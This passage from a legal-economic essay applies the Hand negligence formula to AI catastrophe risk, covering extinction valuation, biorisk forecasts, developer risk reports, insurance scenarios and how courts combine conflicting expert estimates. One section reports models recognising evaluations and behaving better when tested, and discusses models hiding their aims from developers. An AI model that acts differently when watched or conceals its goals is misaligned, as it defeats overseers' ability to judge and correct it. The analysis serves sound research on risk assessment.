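In Jones's main model, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of output every year. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs. It is also zero in the main model if the risk is 0.1% and everything else stays the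 same.

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. At his figure of $56,000 for a year's consumption, it adds up to about $88,000 per person over ten years. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model seems to compare one year's cost with ten years of protection. His simpler point still holds, because removing a 1% risk altogether would be worth $100,000 to each person. But a precaution that removes a third of the risk is worth only a third as much, and Jones had to assume how much risk the money would remove.

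### People who have not been born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Jones finds that counting one future generation of the same size as the present one raises the recommended spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of output.

How much future lives add to the total depends mostly on the discount rate. Agencies discount future benefits partly because money can earn a return in the meantime and partly because people prefer benefits sooner. Their annual rates have ranged from 2% to 7%. At 3%, a life worth $14.2 million today is worth about $740,000 if it is lost in 100 years and about $5 if it is lost in 500. If 130 million people were born every year forever, their lives would add about $62 quadrillion at 3%, or about $185 quadrillion at 1%, to the $114 quadrillion for people alive now. Without discounting, the total would have no limit.

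Kysar objects in *Discounting . . . on Stilts* that discounting presupposes, without justification, an answer to what the present owes the future. The objection is strong for extinction. Discounting a future repair bill is sensible because money invested now can compensate someone later, but nobody can compensate people whom extinction has prevented from existing. Yet with a discount rate of zero, effects in the distant future would outweigh everything else.

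Negligence law has a more basic difficulty with these people, because someone who never exists has suffered no injury and can't sue. American courts generally let a child who is born alive sue over an injury before birth, so a catastrophe that left later generations sick or poor might give them recognizable claims, but after extinction no such children would be born. Courts that refuse to award damages for the years a dead person lost seem unlikely to count the lost years of people who were never conceived.

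Arguably, L in the Hand formula measures how bad the harm is, which need not equal the damages anyone could recover. The two already differ in wrongful-death law. Those who think future people count argue that there could be enormous numbers of them, that their lives would probably be good, and that a world with more good lives is better. Many people reject the last step because they think it matters that people's lives go well, but not that more people with good lives come into existence. A judge has no obvious legal basis for deciding between these views.

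A court could avoid the dispute by counting what living people would pay for humanity to continue. Shulman and Thornley suggest something similar for governments, which could spend as much as present citizens want on refuges to help civilization recover. Parents and grandparents care what happens after they die, so counting this value would make L larger than the total value of individual lives, but nobody has established by how much.

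Counting future people can also raise B, because precautions may deprive them of benefits. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics argues that including them does not change the balance for collider research, since they would share in its benefits too. The argument is strongest when the precaution means giving up a technology forever. If a developer delays a model by a year, future generations lose only what that extra year would have given them.

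### When the expected loss is infinite

So far L has been a single number, but a developer's conduct could lead to many outcomes, some much worse than others. The expected loss is then the sum of the losses from all of them, each weighted by its probability. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) shows that this sum can be infinite, a result called the "dismal theorem".

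Suppose future changes in living standards follow a bell curve. If the width of the curve is known, terrible outcomes are so improbable that they add little to the expected harm. But for unprecedented events, people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for the chance that the true curve is wider produces a "fat tail", in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly. In the standard model, an extra dollar becomes more and more valuable as people approach having nothing, so the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the expected harm has no finite value. This holds for any finite number of observations.

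Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simpler version. Let c be consumption and α, a number above 1, be how strongly people dislike risk. The harm at low consumption grows like c^(1−α), and the probability of ending up near c shrinks like c^k, where a small k means a fat tail. The expected loss is finite only if

k + 2 − α > 0.

It is finite when k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, but infinite when k = 1 and α = 3.5. A fat tail is therefore not enough by itself to make it infinite.

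Nordhaus rejects the assumption that having nothing is infinitely bad. If it were, humanity should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if it had only a one in 10^1,000,000 chance of hitting the Earth, which nobody would do. He also points out that the theorem does not model policy. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they should not affect what anyone does, however large the expected loss. A precaution has infinite value only if it lowers the chance of outcomes far enough into the tail.

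The economist Robert Pindyck, also replying to Weitzman, argues that if there is a limit to how much an extra dollar can matter, averting a fat-tailed risk need not be worth more than averting a thin-tailed one. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2014) argue separately that the value of preventing one catastrophe depends on what is done about the others. In an example from the American Economic Association, removing the threat of climate change makes an asteroid defense less valuable, even though the asteroids are as dangerous as before. A court hearing one case about one AI system cannot easily take this into account.

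Weitzman knew that the expected loss is finite only if something limits it, so he assumed that consumption can't fall below a minimum at which people die. He tied this minimum to something like the value of a statistical life for civilization as a whole. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%. The expected loss grows without limit as the value rises, and he admitted that the right value is very uncertain.

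If L in the Hand formula counts only living people, it has an upper limit, because the worst outcome on this measure is that they all die. The limit depends on which people are counted and what dollar value each life is given. The table shows the break-even probability for two precautions against extinction: the $150 million safety step and withholding a model that would have earned $50 billion.

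| What L includes | L | Break-even, $150 million | Break-even, $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's reduced value | $600 trillion | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 12,000 |
| Americans alive today | $4.7 quadrillion | 1 in 31 million | 1 in 94,000 |
| Everyone alive today | $114 quadrillion | 1 in 760 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Everyone alive and all future births, discounted at 3% | $175 quadrillion | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 in 3.5 million |
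| The same without discounting | infinite | none | none |

If the safety step lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, the formula requires it on every row, so the court does not have to choose a limit. If holding back the model achieves the same reduction, the formula requires it when L covers everyone alive but not when L covers only Americans. The court would then have to decide whose deaths count before deciding whether the developer was negligent.

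## Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

If each death is valued at $14.2 million, a $150 million precaution against a catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people breaks even when it lowers the catastrophe's probability by about 1 in 9,500. Evidence on whether a precaution does this could come from forecasts, experiments, developers' own risk reports or insurers' methods. The most detailed figures are for an epidemic that people cause with help from AI.

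### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. They asked respondents how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had gained certain abilities, and if companies and governments had adopted certain safeguards.

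| Assumption | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The assumption about the virology test had already come true. The researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could match the best team on the test. Most of the forecasters had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply a yearly risk of 1.5%. But an expert who learned that a model had passed so early might instead decide that the test was a worse indicator of danger than they had thought.

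The safeguards had two parts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. AI companies would keep the inner workings of their most advanced models private and protect those models against "jailbreaking", or being tricked into ignoring their restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and orders.

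### What the safeguards would be worth

If AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, the safeguards cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a ΔP of 0.85 percentage points. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is a loss of $1.42 trillion, so the safeguards avert about $12 billion in expected loss each year, or 850 deaths on average. A precaution that costs a developer $150 million a year would pass the Hand formula if it achieved about an eightieth of that risk reduction.

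A plaintiff could not simply claim the whole 0.85-point reduction. A developer can't make governments regulate DNA companies or stop a rival from releasing an unprotected model, and attackers who can use the rival's model lose little when one developer improves its safeguards. The figure also assumes that AI has already made half of non-experts capable of producing a virus. If AI has added nothing to the 0.3% baseline, safeguards on AI can remove hardly any risk. Finally, the figure is the difference between two medians. The median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other, so possibly no expert expected exactly that reduction.

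The loss could be much larger than $1.42 trillion, because 100,000 deaths is only the minimum that counts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses older forecasts of how much genetically engineered pathogens will add to each person's yearly risk of death, starting around 2037. The increase is 0.0021 percentage points based on superforecasters' answers and 0.0385 based on experts' answers. For eight billion people, that is an average of about 170,000 or 3 million deaths a year. A 0.3% chance of exactly 100,000 deaths comes to an average of only 300. If the older forecasts are even roughly right, most of the expected loss comes from epidemics far deadlier than the minimum, and $12 billion a year is much too low.

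The experts' figure in these older forecasts is also 18 times the superforecasters'. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, describes a similar pattern in a 2022 forecasting tournament, where superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe and extinction than experts did. The two groups came closest on natural pathogens, with medians of 1% and 0.85%, perhaps because natural epidemics have a long historical record.

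### An experiment with novices

Forecasts of this kind depend partly on whether AI can help an untrained person make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made is not known to cause disease. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the laboratory work.

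The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 69% compared with 55%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

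This trial is too weak to show that a developer's model adds nothing to P, though a developer could cite it as evidence of that. Because so few people finished, the researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

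A court applying the Hand formula couldn't treat "no significant difference" as a ΔP of zero, because an effect too uncertain to be statistically significant can still matter. Suppose that novices account for a tenth of the 0.3% yearly risk and that AI multiplies their part of it by 1.4. AI then adds 0.012 percentage points, an expected loss of $170 million a year for a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people. A $150 million precaution would just pass if it removed nearly all of the increase. The one-tenth figure is invented, and carrying out an attack is much harder than succeeding in a laboratory that supplies all the materials.

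The models in the trial are also more than a year old. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested over 30 advanced systems, describes an extraordinary pace of development. Newer models could help most with choosing the right DNA fragments and reagents, where the older ones failed. Hong and colleagues mention specialized biology systems that already make fewer such errors and warn against using their own results as a worst-case estimate.

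*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports another experiment, in which access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. This suggests that AI helps beginners much more with planning and analysis than with physical work. Better models should help even more with planning and analysis, but a trial of old models can't show how much better ones would help with physical work.

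### How the trial changed the forecasts

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before and after they learned the results of this trial. The median forecaster had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. So experts have recently underestimated how soon a model would match virologists on a written test and overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory.

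The same people estimated the chance that in 2028 humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and another quarter were at or above 1%, two hundred times as high. The table applies these figures to a precaution costing $150 million a year, assuming the outbreak kills 100,000 people.

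| Forecast | Yearly risk | Expected loss per year | Share of the risk the precaution must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.005% | $71 million | more than all of it |
| Median | 0.3% | $4.3 billion | 3.5% |
| Upper quartile | 1% | $14.2 billion | 1.1% |

On the upper two rows, a modestly effective precaution is worth its cost. On the bottom quarter's figures, even a perfect one is not, unless the outbreak would kill many more than 100,000 people. (How a court should choose between such figures is a question for the next section.)

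Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also narrowed, but this may be partly because the forecasters had seen each other's answers and moved toward the group.

The first median was still 0.3%. In the earlier study, experts had said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on the troubleshooting test. By the time of the new survey, o3 had done so, yet a different group of forecasters gave the old baseline for a slightly broader outcome. Some of them may not have known about o3, but the contrast is still a reason to be wary of the 1.5% figure.

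Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of a future trial would change their estimates. If 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, the extra 0.4 percentage points would add $5.7 billion a year to the expected harm. But the forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in 2030.

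### Developers' ratings

Developers also assess the risks of their own models, which they know better than anyone else, but they mostly describe those risks in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers among other things whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended ("misalignment"). Its main claims about misalignment contain no percentages. For example, it says that the "expected harm from known misalignment is low" and that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not discovered is "very unlikely".

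A court can't compare the price of a precaution with the expected harm (P × L) if the probability is given only as "low." For a loss of $200 billion, a risk of 1 in 1,000 makes the expected loss $200 million, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 makes it $2 million. A developer could reasonably call either risk low, but the Hand formula would require a $10 million precaution that removed the risk only in the first case.

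Ratings in words also make it hard to tell how much a risk has changed. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic raised one rating from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The rating covers hazards less severe than mass death, such as models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions. Outsiders can tell that the company now considers the risk higher, but not whether it has doubled or grown tenfold.

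Verbal ratings of probability are also hard to combine. Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" with four narrower claims, two of which it rates "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several claims together can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Without numbers, nobody outside the company can check how much it allowed for the risk of a shared failure. A legitimate reason to avoid numbers is that a precise percentage can suggest knowledge that nobody has. A developer's lawyers may also want to avoid them because a number would give plaintiffs a probability to use in the Hand formula.

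Outside review has been limited. Three researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, assessed the misalignment section (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They say that they relied solely on the report and that Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

The safeguards that a risk estimate assumes may also not be running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and that the company downgraded its own February verdict. A filter contributes nothing to ΔP while it is off, so a court would want to know how well a safeguard worked in practice as well as in tests.

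### When a model suspects a test

Developers' ratings rely heavily on tests in which a model has a chance to misbehave. If the model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in real use, so the result is weaker evidence about P. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model able to deceive could appear harmless during an evaluation and act differently after release.

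AISI looked for this in the tests it runs before companies release their models. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether someone might be evaluating it, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's results, concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

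Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing. A safe model passes a certain test 99% of the time, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognize the test passes 10% of the time. If a dangerous model never recognizes the test, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1%. If a dangerous model recognizes the test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 82% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 8%. Repeating the test helps only if the model sometimes fails to recognize tests of that kind.

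The 80% in this example is plausible. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. A model's written output is therefore a poor guide to whether it has recognized a test.

However, a model can notice a test without behaving differently because of it. A model that suspects a test almost everywhere may also suspect one in real use, in which case its behavior in tests could be a fair sample of its behavior in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws this distinction for Mythos 5.2. When Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its own audits, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. But cheema criticizes the company for offering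 little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or even in which direction.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers strengthened it. If the same is true of newer models, good test results make them look safer than they are. A developer using such results to show that P is small would need to estimate the size of this effect, perhaps by repeating the tests with that awareness suppressed.

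### Scenarios for underwriters

Insurers routinely put prices on disasters that have never happened, and one proposal would apply their methods to AI. Three Harvard students and Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government there, suggested a process in which one group invents catastrophes and another estimates their probability and cost. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a standard insurance model. If N(t) is the number of catastrophes in t years and Zᵢ is the loss from each, the total loss is

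X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

In the simplest version, catastrophes occur at a constant average rate λ, and their size doesn't depend on how many there are. The expected loss over t years is then λ × t × the average of Z. With a rate of 0.003 a year and an average loss of $1.42 trillion, the expected loss is about $4.3 billion a year, matching the median row of the table above.

For AI, both λ and Z have to cover events that nobody has seen and some that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past AI catastrophes would put λ at zero. Carpenter and colleagues therefore divide events into those that people have observed, those imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. In their proposal, teams of writers would keep moving events out of the last group by composing detailed scenarios. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would assign each scenario a probability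 and a distribution of losses. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would then repeat.

Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers to be independent of the underwriters, which seems wise because a vivid story can feel more likely than it is, especially to the person who wrote it. They also want the scenarios to include what could have stopped the catastrophe. This may be the most useful part for negligence law, since underwriters could estimate a scenario's probability with and without a precaution, and the difference would be ΔP.

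Their precedent is American terrorism insurance. Under a federal program, the government describes hypothetical attacks to insurers and asks how much they would lose. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta, and the government specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers can estimate their losses by looking up which buildings and workers they insure near that corner. But they aren't asked how likely this attack is, and they have no comparable records from which to estimate that. The precedent is therefore better evidence that underwriters can estimate L than that they can estimate P.

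AI risk would be even harder to price. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) notes that private insurance works best when insurers can identify the victims and measure the harm, and that governments often have to share the cost of rarer disasters such as nuclear accidents. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can't remove the deepest uncertainty, because people will fail to imagine some catastrophes however many scenarios they write. Several teams of underwriters could separately price a catastrophe that someone has imagined, which would at least show how far they disagree.

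## How a court can choose between conflicting probability estimates

Suppose an AI developer skipped a $150 million precaution that would have halved the risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. The catastrophe happens, the victims sue, and nine experts testify about how likely it was beforehand. Five say 0.01%, three say 1% and one says 20%. (Forecasters of human-caused epidemics have disagreed about as widely.)

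The Hand formula requires a single probability of harm. The precaution's cost equals the expected harm it prevents if it lowers the risk by 0.075 percentage points. Since the precaution halves the risk, the developer was negligent in not taking it if the risk without it was above 0.15%. Four of the experts put the risk above that figure and five put it below.

### The standard of proof and the chance of harm

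The standard of proof, "more likely than not", applies to breach as well as causation. It sets how confident the jurors must be in a claim, including a claim about the chance of harm. If the plaintiff says that the developer ran a 1% risk of catastrophe, she has to persuade the jurors that the risk probably was 1%, and the developer can't defeat her claim by pointing out that 1% is far below 50%.

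The two probabilities are harder to distinguish when the experts disagree. Suppose the jurors trust all nine experts equally. If they ask whether the risk was more likely than not above 0.15%, the plaintiff loses, because the chance of that is four in nine, or 44%. They could instead ask how large the risk was for a developer who couldn't tell which expert was right. The plaintiff then wins, because a one-in-nine chance that the risk was 20% is enough by itself to justify the precaution.

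Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide only how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The second question seems closer to that instruction. A driver who thinks there is a 40% chance that her brakes have failed shouldn't set off just because they probably work. The plaintiff would still have to meet the usual standard of proof for the underlying facts, such as what the developer's tests had shown and what experts knew at the time.

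The catastrophe is evidence about which expert was right. Jurors who initially trusted all nine experts equally should now be about 87% confident in the one who put the risk at 20%, because the others thought the disaster was much less likely. This inference is sound, but it can't help the plaintiff prove breach, because courts judge breach by what people could have known before the accident.

### Combining the nine estimates

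The jurors could take the median (the middle estimate), the average, or the geometric mean (the ninth root of the nine estimates multiplied together).

| Method | Combined risk | Expected loss averted by halving it | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.01% | $10 million | No |
| Geometric mean | 0.11% | $108 million | No |
| Average | 2.6% | $2.6 billion | Yes |

Nobody can move the median by exaggerating. If the most worried expert had said 90% instead of 20%, the median would still be 0.01%. It also gives the same answer as asking whether the risk was more likely than not above the break-even point. But it can change abruptly when the experts form two camps. If one of the five cautious experts had said 1%, the median would have risen a hundredfold and the precaution would have been worth $1 billion.

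The case for the average comes from probability theory. If each expert has an equal chance of being right, the overall risk is

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₉) / 9.

Averaging the experts' estimates follows the same reasoning as adding the risk that a safety argument is flawed to the risk the argument predicts. Jurors can give more weight to the estimates of experts who deserve more trust. Franzoni notes in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (2021) that only the average matters to people who don't mind uncertainty about the odds themselves.

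A serious objection to averaging is that it rewards whoever hires the expert with the highest estimate. It would take 142 experts who say 0.01% to outweigh one who says 20%. In this example, however, the verdict doesn't depend on the 20% estimate. Without it, the average is still 0.38%, and the precaution averts about $380 million in expected harm.

The geometric mean gives less influence to high estimates but more to very low ones. If one of the five cautious experts had said one in a billion, the geometric mean would have fallen from 0.11% to 0.03%. If one had said zero, the mean would have been zero regardless of the other eight estimates.

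Whether the average or the geometric mean is better depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose the true risk is 0.1%, but half the experts trying to measure it overestimate it tenfold, at 1%, and half underestimate it tenfold, at 0.01%. The geometric mean of their estimates is exactly right, and the average is about five times too high. Suppose instead that the experts hold two rival theories about how the system works, and that the theories are equally likely to be true. The risk is 1% if the first is true and 0.01% if the second is. The chance of catastrophe is then the average, about 0.5%.

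Disagreements about AI catastrophes seem to be mostly of this second kind. People differ over whether a model could hide its aims from its developer, or whether an attacker with good instructions would still fail in the laboratory. That favors averaging the estimates, weighted by how well each theory has done so far. But some of the disagreement is surely error, since hardly anyone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk by intuition, and this error will make the average too high.

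### Rules for unknown odds

Some people would say the jurors shouldn't combine the estimates at all. Tran describes AI risk as "Knightian uncertainty", in which nobody can determine the probability or the severity of the harm. Economists also call this ambiguity. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people treat ambiguity differently from ordinary risk. For example, many would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn that is half red than from one with an unknown mix of colors.

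The most cautious response is to plan for the worst case by treating the highest plausible probability as the true one. *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity* (Franzoni, 2015) models someone with an unlimited dislike of ambiguity as behaving this way. The highest of the nine experts' estimates is 20%, so the developer would have to buy any precaution that halved the risk for less than $20 billion. One expert's estimate would then decide the case. Precautions can also have a worst case of their own. If withholding a model might delay a cure for a common disease, planning for the worst requires both releasing the model and withholding it.

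A milder rule gives extra weight to both the best and the worst outcome. Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, use a version with two numbers. The first, δ, measures how little confidence someone has in their own estimate of the probability, π. The second, α, measures how pessimistic they are, from 0 to 1. Such a person gives an accident the weight

δα + (1 − δ)π.

An extreme pessimist (α = 1) who estimates the risk at 0.01% but has 1% doubt about the estimate (δ = 0.01) gives the accident a weight of about 1%, a hundred times its estimated probability. At that weight, a precaution that halved the size of a $200 billion loss would be worth about $1 billion instead of $10 million.

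Under this rule, a precaution that halves the probability of an accident reduces only π and leaves the extra weight δα unchanged. In the Hand formula, it would therefore be worth slightly less than $10 million, even to the extreme pessimist. Chakravarty and Kelsey mostly consider precautions that make accidents smaller, because people who don't know a probability can hardly know how much care would lower it. They expect most of their results to apply also to precautions that make accidents rarer, but the rule gives a pessimist no extra reason to buy one unless it makes the accident impossible. For an AI developer, the rule would favor containing a failure over preventing one.

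Franzoni's 2015 model works differently. People pay a premium to avoid uncertainty, which is

½ × h² × (ρ × V₁ + θ × V₂).

Here h is the loss, V₁ is the ordinary variance of an event that may or may not happen, and V₂ measures how widely the plausible probabilities are spread. ρ and θ measure how much people dislike each kind of uncertainty. A precaution is worth more than its average effect if it also narrows the spread of probabilities, as it would if it halved every expert's estimate.

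But some precautions widen the spread of expert estimates. Suppose all the experts agree that a model carries a 1% risk. The developer could add a new safety technique that half of them think would remove the risk and half think would do nothing. The average estimate would fall to 0.5%, but the experts would now disagree. Franzoni concludes that courts should be slower to require such measures if the victims dislike ambiguity. Aversion to ambiguity could therefore count against untested safety methods. The formula is also an approximation that works best for small losses, so its figures are unreliable for a catastrophe.

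### How injurers respond to ambiguity

Several economists have used these rules to predict how much care people take when they might have to pay for an accident. *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity* (Teitelbaum, 2007) studies an injurer who is unsure of the probability of an accident. As ambiguity grows, a pessimistic injurer takes more care and an optimistic one takes less. Neither negligence nor strict liability generally leads to the right amount of care, but negligence is more robust to ambiguity. This is because injurers under negligence only have to decide whether to meet the level of care the court has set, while those under strict liability have to work out the best level using their own distorted view of the risk.

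Chakravarty and Kelsey find the same when victims can take care too. In a numerical example of theirs, the right amount of care is π/2, but under strict liability the injurer chooses

[δα + (1 − δ)π] / 2.

If the probability is 1%, an extremely pessimistic injurer with 10% doubt takes about eleven times too much care, while an extremely optimistic one with the same doubt takes 10% too little. Excessive care can make companies abandon projects that would have benefited society. Under negligence, the pessimist takes exactly the required care, because that removes any chance of having to pay. The optimist does too, unless the doubt is very large. When the probability is 25%, for example, the doubt would have to be above about 94% for the optimist to take less than the required care.

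These results are less helpful to a court than they appear, because Chakravarty and Kelsey assume that the court knows π. They suggest that it could learn π from similar past accidents, but accept that there is a case for dropping the assumption. A court with nine conflicting experts and no past catastrophes might set the standard of care far too high or too low, and developers would follow it anyway. Not every model favors negligence. Mondello's *Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories* (2013) considers uncertainty about major harm and finds that injurers take the same level of care under both rules, and that this level is never the best one.

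In Franzoni's 2015 model, strict liability is better when the injurer dislikes uncertainty less than the victims do and can estimate the risk more precisely. That probably describes AI developers, who know their own systems better than the public does. Negligence is better when the harm is spread thinly over many people. A $200 billion property loss comes to about $600 per American, which most could bear, but deaths can't be spread out this way.

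In 2021 Franzoni considered injurers and victims who disagree about the probability of harm, though each side's estimate fits the evidence. Because victims bear the remaining risk under negligence, Franzoni thinks the standard of care should follow the victims' estimate. A court could then choose between the estimates without pooling them. If the public reasonably believed that the risk was 1%, the precaution would be worth $1 billion to them, and a developer who skipped it would be negligent even if it sincerely believed the risk was 0.01%. But members of the public have different estimates, so a court would still have to decide whose to use.

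### Which experts the jury hears

A judge must admit an expert's estimate before jurors can weigh it. In federal courts the test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told trial judges to check that an expert's method is reliable. Judges can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards govern its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. The side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements for reliability.

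Estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe do badly on this test because nobody can check them by experiment and their error rate is unknown. The problem affects the expert who says 0.01% as much as the one who says 20%. Excluding both would favor the defendant, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof and loses without any evidence of the risk.

Judges have some freedom in assessing expert estimates, because the Supreme Court held in *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) that the *Daubert* questions are not a fixed checklist. But under *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), they may exclude an opinion that goes too far beyond the data. A plaintiff would therefore do best to build her estimate from testable parts, such as how often the model's filters failed and how useful its answers were to an attacker. An expert could also cite a record of successful forecasts on other questions,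 although such a record mostly concerns more common events.

The judge's choice of which experts to admit could settle the case. If the judge excludes only the expert who said 20%, the average still shows breach, but if the judge excludes everyone who said 1% or more, the average falls to 0.01% and the developer wins. Under *Daubert*, judges are supposed to examine experts' methods rather than their conclusions, so they should not exclude an expert just for holding a minority view.

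Many lawsuits against AI companies will be in state courts, some of which use other tests. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California's Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of an expert who had forecast enormous profits for a small dental implant company, because it considered the forecast speculative. A developer sued in California would probably cite that case to challenge any forecast of an AI catastrophe.

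### The developer's own words

A plaintiff may not need an expert to present a probability estimate to the jury. Under the federal rules of evidence, a company's statements, and those its employees make about their work while employed, are not hearsay when an opponent uses them against the company. Courts have traditionally been lenient about admitting opinions in such statements, so jurors might hear a chief executive's guess about the risk even if the judge had excluded an expert who made the same guess. The judge could still exclude the executive's guess if it was much more likely to prejudice the jurors than to inform them.

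Public warnings are better evidence that a developer knew of a danger than of how large the danger was. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it gave no probability. When leaders do give a number, it usually covers the whole industry over many years. Suppose a chief executive said that AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within a decade. If 50 major models shared that risk equally, each would account for 0.2 percentage points. A precaution that halved the risk from one model would lower it by 0.1 points, which is above the break-even figure of 0.075. With 100 models, the reduction would be 0.05 points, which is below it.

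Internal documents about a particular model would be much stronger evidence. Plaintiffs have already made this kind of claim in suits over suicides. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed.

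Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions. He thinks a company would invite punitive damages if it admitted releasing a dangerous model without being able to reduce the risk. If he is right, it is risky for a developer to argue that nobody knew the probability of harm, even when that is true.

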